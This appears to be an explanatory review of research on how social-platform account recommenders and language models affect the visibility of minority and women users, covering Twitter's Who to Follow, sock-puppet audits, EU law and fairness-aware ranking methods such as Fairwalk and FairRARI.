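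The fit is weak evidence that a growth rule is the true cause, because all four networks are small and two rules can produce similar rankings for different reasons. The physics articles, for example, had the strongest homophily of the four, above 0.9 in both subfields on the 0-to-1 scale, yet a rule without homophily reproduced their ranking best. This is consistent with the growth models, in which near-complete separation leaves neither group with a large advantage.

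### What an offline test cannot capture

The researchers did not have access to any platform's production system. They ran standard algorithms with short lists and no filters, whereas Twitter was already blending about 20 algorithms by 2013. A result for SALSA on Tuenti is therefore evidence about SALSA and Tuenti's network, but not about the suggestions Tuenti showed its users. Mock notes that Instagram's algorithms are proprietary and that the researchers used ones similar to those Instagram probably adopted.

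Recorded links are also an imperfect substitute for follows. The Tuenti links are wall posts and the Instagram links are likes and comments, so people who follow many accounts but rarely interact with them hardly appear in the data. Wall posts probably reflect close friendships more than a follow graph does, since a user can follow a celebrity without writing to them. If friendships are more homophilic than follows, the Tuenti results overstate the mixing patterns that cause the visibility gaps. The results could also understate the gaps, because a network of wall posts contains fewer of the huge accounts that dominate suggestions on X.

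Sampling creates a related problem. When a researcher keeps a sample of 500,000 accounts, every link to an account outside the sample disappears, along with the two-step paths through that account. Accounts with many contacts outside the sample lose the most paths, and they may not be evenly split between the two groups.

Errors in the group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose women are 26% of the most-recommended accounts and researchers misread one name in ten for each gender. They would measure women's share as about 31%, because men outnumber women in this group and so more men would be mislabeled as women than the reverse. Errors that depend on popularity are more dangerous. For instance, successful women may more often use a brand name that the method reads as male or cannot read at all. Inferring gender from names also leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

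Age is a particularly weak stand-in for minority status. Users under 16 may be fewer than older users but still central to a platform that teenagers made popular. Their gains on Tuenti show that an algorithm can favour a numerical minority, but give little reason to expect the same for an ethnic minority whose members receive fewer follows from the majority. The age cut-off is also arbitrary, and moving it from 16 to 30 makes young people on the same platform part of the majority.

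Few datasets combine a large social network with reliable information on race, ethnicity or disability. Profiles often have fields for age and gender, which is probably why these attributes dominate the research. The networks of Espín-Noboa and colleagues each have a single attribute with two values. The paper lists this as a limitation because such data cannot describe, for example, people who are both poor and of colour. Much of what researchers say about recommenders and racial minorities therefore relies on models whose assumptions they have not checked against recorded links between racial groups.

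Newer network data come from Bluesky, a decentralised platform that opened to everyone in February 2024 after a year by invitation. *Bluesky* (2024) analyses the platform's complete network. Users had built more than 39,000 custom feeds, though relatively few people took part. They also share "starter packs", lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) studies the topics and social ties behind these packs. Because users compile the packs, a group's visibility in them depends on whom those users think to include.

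Mastodon shows posts in chronological order, but its developer documentation also includes account suggestions. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) describes the platform as having no recommendation algorithms, which is accurate only for the order of posts. Who receives recommendations therefore still matters on Mastodon.

A researcher could already run SALSA or ALS on Bluesky's follow graph, and would no longer have to use wall posts or likes as a substitute for follows. It would be harder to find out which group each user belongs to. Guessing ethnicity or disability from names, photos or posts would introduce errors of unknown size and expose people who chose not to disclose this information. Asking a sample of users would be more reliable, but the sample would have to include enough members of small groups, including enough with many followers, to measure how visible these groups are among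 the most popular accounts.

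## What happened on live platforms and what outside audits can see

On a live platform, unlike in an offline test, users accept some suggestions and ignore others, and they would have found some of the accepted accounts anyway. Usually only the platform has the records needed to measure the effect of its suggestions, and the strongest study comes from a team that included a Twitter employee.

### The launch of Who to Follow

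Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. Su and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment, an abrupt change whose timing has little to do with the outcome under study. They compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose from an average of 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, or about 22%. The increase remained after they allowed for user growth and the day of the week, and Twitter released no other major product at the time.

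Comparing total follows before and after the launch avoids two problems with the simpler method of counting clicks on the "Follow" button next to each suggestion. The click count could be too high, because some users would have followed the account anyway, or too low, because others notice a suggestion and follow the account later by another route.

Accounts at every level of popularity gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by roughly 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with at least 100,000.

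As in the mathematical models, the slower natural growth of popular accounts explains part of the difference. Users' choices widened it. In data from October 2015, users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. Su and colleagues suggest that people may trust names they recognise, or that the system has more data on popular accounts and can match them to users better.

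Twitter probably reduced how often it suggested very popular accounts, but a high acceptance rate can outweigh that reduction. If a celebrity gets half as many suggestions per follower as a moderately popular account, and users accept them three times as often, the celebrity gains 1.5 times as many new follows per existing follower as the other account.

The network changed less overall than these growth rates might suggest. Accounts with 10,000 or fewer followers received 75% of new follows before the launch and 71% after it. The share of new follows that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%, probably because popular accounts seldom follow strangers back. The share of new follows between people who already had a contact in common rose from 72% to 75%.

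These estimates cover only the first weeks, and users might have made some of the extra follows a few months later anyway. Su and colleagues also point out that, in the long run, people without the recommender might have turned to generic lists of accounts to follow, which could have concentrated attention even more.

### From popular accounts to minority accounts

The launch study sorted accounts by popularity and had no information on gender, ethnicity or any other group. Its results imply harm to a minority only if the minority is scarcer among very popular accounts than among the rest, and if accounts with equal follower counts benefit about equally regardless of group. The second condition is doubtful because minority accounts received fewer suggestions than equally popular majority accounts in the offline tests on Tuenti and Pokec.

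Suppose both facts hold, and a minority receives 30% of new follows among accounts with up to 10,000 followers but only 10% among larger ones. With Twitter's figures, its share of all new follows would fall from 25.0% to 24.2%. The number of new follows it receives would still rise from about 1.93 million to 2.30 million a day, an increase of 19%, compared with 25% for the majority.

The loss is small because only four percentage points of new follows moved from smaller accounts to larger ones. Even if the minority had no accounts above 10,000 followers, its share of new follows would drop only from 22.5% to 21.3%. Several years of such shifts could add up to much more, but four weeks of data cannot show whether they did. A minority overrepresented among the larger accounts would gain from the same change.

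Twitter also launched only one recommender, so its results cannot show whether another would have favoured popular accounts less. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010) had already compared recommenders in an experiment at IBM. They divided users of SocialBlue, the company's internal social network, into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from one of four algorithms. According to Su and colleagues, the friend-of-friend method gave disproportionate gains to people who were already popular, as it later did on Twitter.

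The IBM design is in some ways better for studying minorities, because it compares algorithms on the same platform at the same time. But its groups were too small for this. A 10% minority would have had about 60 members in each group, and the best-connected 1% of a group would have been six people. Colleagues at one company may also choose contacts differently from strangers on a public platform.

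### Perceived gender and visibility on Twitter

Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues (2016) provide evidence on the first of the two missing facts for women in *Twitter's Glass Ceiling*. They analysed a random sample of 94,645 accounts active in February 2015. They used first names and profile photos to infer the gender that other users would perceive, and could assign about 54% of the accounts to women or men. Most of the rest had no recognisable first name or usable photo.

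Women were typically slightly more visible than men, with a median of 200 followers compared with 163. Among the most visible accounts, men were more visible than women. The researchers divided the accounts into quarters by follower count and compared men with women in each quarter, adjusting for account age, activity, verified status and 20 common topics.

| Quarter of accounts by followers | Men's expected followers relative to women's |
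|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.98 |
| Highest | 2.24 |

The method partly explains why the differences in the lower quarters are small. Half the accounts in the sample had 204 followers or fewer, so accounts in the two lower quarters could not differ by more than 204 followers. Only the top quarter has no upper limit. The table is therefore good evidence of a gap in the top quarter, but weak evidence that men and women compete on equal terms below it.

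The figure of 2.24 is also less precise than it looks, because average follower counts in the top quarter can depend heavily on a few very large accounts and on which gender the method assigns to them. The largest account had 42 million followers, about a third of all the followers in the sample. Some other statistical models did not produce a stable estimate, but those that did gave similar results.

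Other measures show smaller or opposite gaps. In the top quarter, men's expected retweets were 1.16 times women's. Women appeared on more user-made lists of accounts on a topic, which Nilizadeh and colleagues regard as a sign of recognised expertise.

The study does not separate the recommender's effect from other causes. By 2015, Who to Follow had been running for more than four years, and follower counts also reflected offline fame, users' preferences and differences in what people posted. Nilizadeh and colleagues suggest that people who were already famous may have brought the gender gap with them to Twitter. Separating these causes would require comparing how quickly women and men with equal follower counts gained followers before and after Who to Follow launched in July 2010. Twitter's old follow records would make that possible, but nobody in this literature has published such a comparison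 by gender.

### Test accounts

Researchers without access to a platform's records can create accounts, program them to behave in a set way, and record what the platform shows them. These accounts are called sock puppets. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), a guide to audits under European law, notes that this method needs no cooperation from the platform. It also warns that even well-trained sock puppets differ from real users, because the auditor has to make assumptions about how people behave.

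In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) used this method for what they describe as the first audit of Who to Follow in live operation. In autumn 2022, they created 20 Twitter accounts. Each began by following one Democratic or Republican candidate in a close Senate race. Ten accounts logged in twice a day and followed everyone in the Who to Follow box except advertisers. The other ten ignored the box and followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers compared these accounts with 928 real users who followed the same candidates.

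| Starting candidate | How the accounts were chosen | Median followers of the accounts followed | Accounts on the candidate's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 396,000 | 41% |
| Democrat | Contacts' retweets | 22,000 | 51% |
| Democrat | Real users' choices | 421,000 | 47% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 232,000 | 20% |
| Republican | Contacts' retweets | 29,000 | 79% |
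| Republican | Real users' choices | 252,000 | 43% |

Twitter suggested accounts that were far more popular than those reached through retweets and about as popular as those real users chose. A recommender that suggests accounts in proportion to their follower counts would produce this result, since a randomly chosen existing follow also leads to a popular account far more often than to an obscure one. The similarity to real users' choices is only suggestive, because those users had older accounts and their own habits.

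Twitter's suggestions also reduced political homogeneity, especially for the accounts that started with a Republican candidate. This fits the two-group calculation, in which each further step through the network mixes the groups more. The test accounts followed nearly everyone Twitter suggested for three to eight weeks, so each new set of suggestions started a little further from the original candidate. But each of the four test groups had at most five accounts, so chance may explain much of the result. Duskin and colleagues acknowledge that the first few random follows may have shaped everything later.

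They measured party leaning, not minority status. A similar audit could label the suggested accounts by gender or another attribute, but the auditor would need to choose the test accounts carefully. In the first case of the two-group calculation, minority accounts make up 27.5% of the suggestions that minority users see and 7.25% of those that majority users see. An auditor who created equal numbers of minority and majority test accounts would measure an average of 17.4%. The true share is 11.3%, because the minority makes up only a fifth of users. Unless the auditor weighted the results by group size, they would miss most of the visibility gap.

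Recording many suggestions doesn't solve this problem, because once an account follows its first suggestion, later ones depend on that choice. A thousand suggestions to one account therefore contain much less information than one suggestion to each of a thousand accounts. Creating more accounts is difficult. Twitter temporarily blocked some of the 20 accounts from following anyone and permanently suspended one.

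Test accounts are better suited to controlled comparisons. An auditor could create pairs that differ only in whether the first ten accounts they follow belong to women or men, then compare the suggestions. This would show how the system responds to a user's early choices, but not how often the whole platform recommends women. Duskin and colleagues left their test accounts' profiles blank and never posted from them, so their audit did not test how the system responds to a user's name, photo or posts.

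They also wrote in 2024 that nobody could then repeat the study, because Twitter had changed the interface researchers used to collect data. An auditor can still read suggestions off the screen, but needs other data to find out how many followers each suggested account has and whom it follows.

### Data donation

In a data donation study, users give researchers a copy of their own records, which they may download from the platform or collect with a browser extension. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a project in which 347 TikTok users donated data on how often they liked videos and how much of each one they watched. Donated data show real behaviour, so researchers do not have to guess what a typical user would do.

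Donated data is more useful for auditing account suggestions if it includes the suggestions people ignored as well as the accounts they followed. A list of followed accounts could show that a person follows few women, but not whether the recommender or the person was responsible. A browser extension that saves each suggestion as it appears would distinguish these two causes, though it might not work inside a phone app.

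Donors can state their own gender or ethnicity, but the researchers would have to classify the thousands of people the system suggested, none of whom agreed to take part. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and small groups remain hard to study because a 10% minority among 347 donors would have only about 35 members.

### Look-alike suggestions on TikTok

The best-known observation about ethnicity and account suggestions came from a much more casual test. In 2020, BuzzFeed News reported that Marc Faddoul, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had noticed that when he followed someone new on TikTok, the accounts it then suggested tended to resemble that person, down to ethnicity and hair colour. He saw the same pattern with a fresh account.

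A BuzzFeed News reporter tried it too. After the reporter followed a woman in a hijab, TikTok suggested other women in hijabs, and after the reporter followed a Black woman, it suggested other Black women. Neither test used a fixed sample or measured resemblance, and Faddoul himself called the evidence anecdotal.

TikTok replied that it could not replicate the results. It said its suggestions were based on user behaviour, so that if people who follow account A also follow account B, the app suggests B to someone who follows A. Faddoul had at first suspected that TikTok analysed profile photos. He accepted that this method, known as collaborative filtering, could explain the pattern, but said it "may also reproduce whatever bias there is in people's behavior".

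His observation and TikTok's explanation are compatible. If followers of one hijab-wearing creator tend to follow others, the app will group these creators together without any information on religion or appearance. Outside auditors cannot tell this apart from image analysis unless they test accounts that look alike but have different followers.

A system can suggest similar-looking accounts without recommending a minority too rarely. If every suggestion matched the group of the account just followed, a minority that received 10% of new follows would also get 10% of suggestions. The system would neither widen nor narrow the existing gap, but people who followed only majority creators would never see a minority creator among their suggestions. Faddoul worried that similar-looking suggestions would make it easier for white creators to gain followers if the most popular creators were already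 white.

### Language models that recommend people

Language models can also recommend people, but without a follow graph. They produce names from patterns in their training text, sometimes with a web search. Most audits of these recommendations so far have studied scientists, because researchers can use publication records to check the names and compare them with a known population.

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six openly available models to name physicists. The tasks included listing the five or 100 most influential experts, finding early-career researchers, and naming someone similar to a given scientist. The researchers repeated each request three times a day for a month and compared the answers with the publication records of the American Physical Society.

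All the models over-represented men and scholars with names perceived as white, and under-represented Asian scientists, relative to their shares of those records. Scholars based in the United States were 30% of the population but more than half of the recommendations in every task, so the models were at least 2.3 times as likely to name an average US scholar as an average scholar from elsewhere.

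The baseline matters here as it does for account recommenders. Someone who asks for the five most influential physicists wants prominent names, not a random sample of everyone who has published. If US physicists have more than half of the most-cited careers, a model could over-represent them relative to population while accurately reflecting citations. This defence is weaker when a user asks for early-career researchers without mentioning fame. Barolo and colleagues found that the models tended to name senior scholars even when asked for junior ones.

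The six models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems have overtaken them. A follow-up with the same main title by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, between December 2025 and January 2026. It examined whether users could improve the lists themselves. Asking for a gender-diverse list increased gender diversity, but asking for only women or for a gender-balanced list led to a larger share of wrong answers. Accuracy stayed high for lists of only men.

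One possible reason is that physics has fewer famous women, so a model that must produce 100 names runs out of women it has reliable information about. Web search improved Gemini's answers overall but reduced gender parity. Current web pages may focus on prominent men even more than the model's training text does, though the experiment did not test this. The study infers gender and ethnicity from names, a method that is noticeably less accurate for ethnicity.

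In the third audit in the series, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) gave 43 models prompts that varied the user's language, location and role. Location affected how diverse the lists were. According to their summary, prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists that favoured highly productive scholars, while prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists. An auditor who tests a model from only one country could therefore miss a gap that affects users elsewhere.

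*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found a more favourable result when it asked three language models to recommend papers. The gender and race of the recommended papers' authors did not differ statistically significantly from the real distribution, though two models recommended white authors slightly less often than their real share. The sample may have been too small to detect a gap, but the shares were close. Recommending papers also differs from recommending people, because a model can choose a paper for its topic without associating the author's name with fame.

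A chatbot's suggestion reaches one user and does not automatically create a follow that shapes the next suggestion, so the feedback loop is weaker than on a social platform. The loop could still operate slowly if people cite, invite or write about those the chatbot suggests, and later models are trained on the resulting texts.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal way to ask for better evidence. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. The Act's definition of a recommender system appears broad enough to include account suggestions.

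However, the Act does not specify how a platform should measure discrimination or which groups it should compare. A platform could discuss discrimination in its feed or advertising without publishing any figures for account suggestions. A useful risk report would include each group's share of recommendations, the baseline, and the results for accounts with equal follower counts. *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposes organising audits around concrete risk scenarios. A scenario specific enough to test would be that women are suggested less often than men with the same number of followers.

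Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Qualifying researchers can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and follower counts. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks whether they are independent, whether they can protect the data and whether the request concerns a systemic risk in the EU. Detailed rules for the second route took effect in October 2025.

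A study of account suggestions needs the second route, because platforms don't publish how often they suggest each account. The most useful data would show, for each account, how often the system suggested it, how often users accepted the suggestion, and how many followers the account had at the time. With this data, a researcher could repeat the 2010 analysis by group without relying on a handful of test accounts.

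The main difficulty would still be knowing which group each user belongs to. Platforms may not know their users' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts how they can process such data. Researchers could recruit users who agree to state their ethnicity, then ask the platform for group totals instead of individual records. A company can also compare groups itself, as LinkedIn has done for some, but outsiders then have to trust its choice of measure.

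### How much a follow still matters

All this research assumes that followers bring visibility. This was safer to assume in 2010, when Twitter's feed mainly showed posts from accounts a user had chosen. Feeds now include many posts from accounts the user does not follow. Linehan (2026) treats this change as the end of an era in an *Irish Times* column, *Social media’s age of the follower is replaced by tyranny*.

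*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the 2024 US presidential election, illustrates the change. It used 120 test accounts, 30 of which followed nobody. Such accounts would have had little to read on Twitter in 2010, but in this audit they served as a neutral comparison for what X showed to left-leaning and right-leaning users. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the audit found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside the user's own network.

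When a feed includes posts from accounts that users don't follow, the effect of a follower gap depends on how the feed selects those posts. Suppose minority accounts have 20% fewer followers than majority accounts, and half of all views come from followers. If the feed distributes the other half without regard to popularity, minority accounts get 10% fewer views. If it promotes posts that already have many likes, and most early likes come from followers, the disadvantage stays close to 20% because followers also help a post reach everyone else.

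Following an account also does not guarantee seeing its posts. Duskin and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found Twitter's algorithmic feed made exposure to posts from followed accounts more unequal. Two accounts with the same number of followers could therefore have their posts seen by different numbers of those followers.

X partly reversed course in July 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported that it had begun showing people more posts from "mutuals", users who follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the algorithm had been missing data on mutuals, so friends appeared less often in replies, which felt "like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Moon (2026), in *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*, also described the change as a boost to replies.

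The change makes mutual follows worth more than one-way follows. A user with 200 followers who follows 150 of them back can get the boost with three quarters of their audience, while a celebrity with a million followers who follows 500 people can get it with at most 0.05%. An account recommender that mainly adds one-way follows to celebrities therefore creates fewer of the ties that X now favours than one that introduces ordinary users to each other.

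The change may help minority users if they have few celebrities but many close mutual contacts. But Bier also expected it to help clusters form around shared interests. If mutual follows mostly stay within a group, the boost will make minority users more visible to each other but not to the majority. X has not published figures showing which effect is larger.

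## Proposed changes to the algorithms

Researchers have proposed changes at four points in an account recommender: the random walk that explores the follow graph, the scores it produces, the choice of which new follows to encourage, and the final list a user sees. All require the platform to know or guess which group each account belongs to. Many of the methods are also designed for a kind of fairness that has little to do with minority visibility.

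### Three kinds of fairness

A visibility gap is unfair to the people a system recommends. A recommender can also be unfair to the people who receive its suggestions if one group's lists contain fewer accounts worth following.

A system can be equally useful to majority and minority users without recommending their accounts in proportion to their numbers, and vice versa. Suppose a network has 100 users, 20 of them in a minority, and each user gets ten suggestions. Majority users see only majority accounts, minority users see five accounts from each group, and everyone finds three of the ten worth following. The system serves both groups equally well, but minority accounts get only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, half their population share. If the system showed everyone two minority and eight majority accounts, each group's share of recommendations would match its share of the population.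 In a homophilic network, though, majority users might then find four useful accounts and minority users only one.

A third group of methods aims for equal accuracy in link prediction. Researchers hide some existing links, mix them with pairs of accounts that have no link, and check whether the algorithm can tell the two kinds of pair apart equally well for every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes statistical parity from equalised odds, which requires equal rates of true and false positives across groups. An algorithm that predicted every follow perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, but if people mostly follow majority accounts, it would also reproduce the whole visibility gap.

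### Changing where the walk goes

Node2vec's suggestions depend on which accounts its random walks visit. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changes only how a walk chooses its next account. The program first picks one of the groups among the current account's contacts, with equal probability, and then picks a random contact from that group. If a user follows eight majority and two minority accounts, an ordinary walk moves to a minority account a fifth of the time, while Fairwalk does so half the time. Each minority account's chance of being the next stop rises from 10% to 25%, while each majority account's chance falls from 10% to about 6%.

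Rahman and colleagues tested this on Instagram data from 2016, with 82,607 users in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London. A link meant that two users followed each other. The researchers used Face++ software to infer gender and race from profile photos, and kept only users for whom one result was clearly more likely than the next. Men were the minority in both cities. For each user, the program took the 100 most similar accounts not yet linked to that user and scored them with a statistical model. It then recommended the best-scoring 20% of all candidate pairs in the network.

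The paper reports a bias score for each group, which measures how far the group's average share of a user's suggestions is from an equal split. The shares in the table are one half minus the score for gender, and one third minus the score for race.

| Minority, as labelled by the software | Share of users | Average share of suggestions, node2vec | Average share of suggestions, Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|---|
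| Los Angeles, men | 37.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% |
| Los Angeles, African | 21.9% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Los Angeles, Asian | 5.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| London, men | 37.7% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| London, African | 15.9% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| London, Asian | 3.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

Fairwalk raised every minority's share of suggestions, but node2vec had already given each minority about its population share or slightly more. Rahman and colleagues count one group's rise from 21.8% to 27.9% as a 53% cut in bias because their ideal is for each racial group to make up a third of suggestions, whatever its size. Relative to its population share, the group went from parity to being over-recommended by about 27%.

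Their other two measures sort recommendations into types by the groups of both the recipient and the recommended account. The first measures how much the fraction of possible pairs that the system recommended varies between types, and it fell by 61% to 91%. The second measures how much the number of recommendations varies between types, and it fell by 21% to 36%. No recommender can score perfectly on both unless the groups are equal in size, because equal fractions would give each group its population share of recommendations, while equal numbers would give every group the same share.

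Rahman and colleagues tested accuracy by hiding a fifth of the friendships and checking how many the system recovered. Precision (the fraction of recommendations that match a hidden friendship) and recall (the fraction of hidden friendships the system finds) were always lower for Fairwalk, and lowest when it balanced race. They interpret this as the system no longer copying the network's biased growth. They may be right, but the test cannot distinguish a poor suggestion from a good one that the user never had a chance to accept.

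Fairwalk has no effect at accounts that follow only one group, because there is only one group to choose. It can also reduce a minority's visibility. In the two-group calculation where both groups send 80% of their follows to the other group, a 20% minority receives 68% of all follows. If every user follows at least one account in each group, Fairwalk's equal choice between groups would cut the minority's share of each step to 50%.

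*CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2021) deals with users who are far from the other group. It first runs ordinary random walks from every account v and records m(v), the fraction of visits that land on accounts outside v's own group. It then reweights each account's links. Links to the account's own group get a total weight of 1 − α, and links to other groups get α, divided equally among those groups if there are several. Within each set, a link's weight is proportional to its original weight times m(u)^p, where u is the account it leads to.

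In the earlier example of a majority user who follows eight majority and two minority accounts, setting α to 0.5 makes the walk cross to the minority half the time, as under Fairwalk. Suppose one of the eight majority accounts has an m of 0.3, because it has many minority contacts, and the other seven have 0.1. With p = 1, the walk moves to the first account 15% of the time and to each of the other seven 5% of the time. With p = 2, the figures are 28% and 3%. Even when a walk stays inside the majority, it therefore tends to move towards accounts from which it can more easily reach the minority.

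If α were 0.1 in this example, the walk would cross to the minority less often than the ordinary walk does. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a larger α where the groups already have many links between them. Among the minority accounts a majority user follows, the formula also gives the most weight to those closest to the majority, so minority users whose contacts are mostly within their own group benefit least.

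Khajehnejad and colleagues report that their method has lower disparity than Fairwalk in link prediction, with a slight loss of accuracy. They tested it on Facebook friendships between Rice University students, grouped by age, and on a Twitter network of 3,560 users, grouped as neutral, liberal or conservative. Disparity here is the variance in accuracy between types of link, such as liberal to liberal or liberal to neutral. An algorithm that correctly classifies 75% of the pairs of each type has zero disparity, even if all the accounts it scores highest belong to the largest group.

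Tests of graph neural networks, which calculate an account's embedding by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours, often have the same limitation. *FairMILE* (2022) presents a framework for learning fair embeddings and compares it with Fairwalk and with FairAdj, a debiased graph autoencoder (a type of graph neural network). The framework improved the parity of predicted links by up to 45.3% over the standard embedding methods. On one dataset its unfairness score was 12.49%, compared with 23.59% for Fairwalk. However, the datasets are citation networks in which every node is a scientific paper, and the scores describe predicted links, so they don't show whether any group of people would appear in more recommendation lists.

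### Guaranteeing a group's share of the score

Fairness-Aware PageRank, a method from 2021, lets a platform choose how much visibility a minority ends up with, which Fairwalk and CrossWalk do not. The platform sets a target φ, and the minority's PageRank scores must add up to that fraction of the total. The survey *FairSNA* (2022) describes one version that changes where the random walk restarts and another that changes how each account passes on its score.

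The first case of the two-group calculation shows how the restart version works. The minority is 20% of users, the majority sends it 5% of its follows, and the minority sends half of its own follows to the majority. Let the walk restart 15% of the time, let t be the chance that a restart lands on a minority account, and let x be the minority's share of all PageRank. Then

x = 0.15t + 0.85 × [0.5x + 0.05(1 − x)].

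If restarts are spread evenly over all users, t is 20% and x is 11.7%. To raise x to 20%, the platform has to start 54% of walks at minority accounts. x can range only from 6.9%, when no walks start at minority accounts, to 31%, when all of them do. *FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) points out that the structure of the network limits the targets this version can reach.

Locally Fair PageRank has no such limit, because every account must pass a fraction φ of its score to the minority. Suppose φ is 40% and a user follows four majority accounts and one minority account, R. In ordinary PageRank, each of the five gets 20% of the score the user passes on. In the simplest locally fair variant, R gets 40% and each majority account gets 15%. If a user follows no minority accounts, the algorithm divides the 40% evenly among all minority accounts in the network. A gentler variant gives R the same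 15% as each majority account and spreads the remaining 25% over the whole minority. Both variants also give the minority a fraction φ of restarts, so its total score is exactly φ.

Guaranteeing the minority a share of the total score does not ensure that minority accounts appear in anyone's suggestions. For example, a personalised version might use a φ of 20% in a network with 200 minority accounts. If a user follows 40 majority accounts and no minority accounts, each step from that user's account gives 0.1% of the score to every minority account and 2% to every followed majority account. If the accounts further along the walk have similar follow lists, the ten highest-scoring suggestions could all be majority accounts even though the minority's total score exactly meets the target. One minority celebrity can also hold the minority's entire share.

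Kariotakis and Konar address part of this problem with FairRARI, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It corrects the scores after every round of the PageRank calculation, without changing the walk or the restarts. If three minority accounts have scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and their target total is 0.16, FairRARI adds 0.02 to each. It also subtracts a constant from each majority account's score, stopping at zero. The next round then spreads these changes through the network. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the procedure always converges to a single set of scores that meets the target.

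Correcting the scores only once, at the end, is cruder. Kariotakis and Konar compared this with their own method, FairRARI, on a network of 92 books about American politics, raising one group's share of the total score from 47% to 90%. The single correction set the scores of 37 of the other group's 49 books to zero, while FairRARI did this to none. FairRARI can also guarantee chosen accounts a minimum score, which prevents a group from meeting its target through a few high-scoring accounts while the rest score very low.

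The evaluation measures how far each method departs from ordinary PageRank by the fraction of the total score it moves. When the target was the share the group already had, FairRARI moved none of the score, whereas the earlier methods typically moved around half. FairRARI added at most 10% to the computing time. The fraction moved shows how closely the new ranking follows the old one, but not whether users would find the suggestions less useful.

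In 21 of the 22 datasets used to test FairRARI, ordinary PageRank already gave each group a share within about two percentage points of its population share. The exception was a network of political blogs, where left-leaning blogs made up 48% of the total but held 25% of the PageRank. The experiments are good evidence that FairRARI can hit a chosen target, but a platform aiming for population parity would have had little to correct in most of these networks.

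FairRARI guarantees groups a share of the score, not positions in the ranking. Kariotakis and Konar separately checked the top of the ranking and found that the favoured group's share of the scores there was generally close to the target, while earlier methods often overshot or undershot it. Their check weights accounts by score, so it doesn't measure the group's share of the top-ranked accounts.

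### Suggesting follows that raise a group's PageRank

A platform can also try to change the network instead of the ranking formula. In *Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness*, Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2022) derive formulas for how individual links affect the balance of PageRank between groups, and use them to choose which new follows to recommend. They describe this as making the network fairer, rather than its algorithms or their outputs. The calculations take time proportional to the size of the network.

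One can work out the effect of a single follow from the PageRank equation. Give each account a "minority score", the fraction of personalised PageRank that ends up on minority accounts when the walk restarts at that account. If a user already follows d accounts and adds one more, and if one ignores walks that later return to the user, the minority's share of all PageRank rises by about

(user's PageRank ÷ 0.15) × 0.85/(d + 1) × (new account's minority score − average minority score of the accounts the user already follows).

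In the network from the restart example, minority accounts have a minority score of 31% and majority accounts have 6.9%. If a majority user follows one minority and 19 majority accounts, the average score of those accounts is 8.1%. If this user has 0.1% of all PageRank and follows another minority account, the minority's total PageRank rises by about 0.006 percentage points. A minority user with equal PageRank who already follows ten accounts from each group would add about half as much by following another minority account. If the majority user followed 200 accounts in the same proportions, the gain would be about a tenth of the 0.006 points.

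A recommender that maximised this gain would therefore concentrate on influential majority users who follow few people. It would also favour minority accounts that mostly follow their own group, because these accounts have the highest minority scores. CrossWalk favours the opposite kind of minority account, so the two methods could help different members of the same minority.

The formula leaves out whether the user would accept the suggestion. A celebrity who follows 20 people may be the most valuable recipient by this formula but the least likely to follow a stranger. A platform would have to multiply each gain by the probability of acceptance, which could change the order considerably. Kariotakis and Konar add that the method is not guaranteed to reach a given share. It also does not account for how the gain is distributed, so a single minority account with a high score could receive most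 of the suggestions.

### Re-ranking the final list

The most direct change is to reorder the candidates after any algorithm has produced them. This targets recommendation share itself. A quota can apply to the number of minority accounts in the list or to the attention they are likely to get. The results differ because users look at the top of a list more than the bottom.

The example below uses the common assumption that attention to the account in position k has a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1). The minority quota is 30%. Each entry gives an account's group and the estimated chance that the user will follow the account after noticing it.

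| Position | Attention weight | Original list | 30% of names | 30% of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Majority, 30% | Majority, 30% | Majority, 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | Majority, 28% | Majority, 28% | Minority, 20% |
| 3 | 0.50 | Majority, 26% | Majority, 26% | Majority, 28% |
| 4 | 0.43 | Majority, 24% | Majority, 24% | Majority, 26% |
| 5 | 0.39 | Majority, 22% | Majority, 22% | Minority, 12% |
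| 6 | 0.36 | Minority, 20% | Minority, 20% | Minority, 10% |
| 7 | 0.33 | Majority, 18% | Majority, 18% | Majority, 24% |
| 8 | 0.32 | Majority, 16% | Majority, 16% | Majority, 22% |
| 9 | 0.30 | Majority, 14% | Minority, 12% | Majority, 18% |
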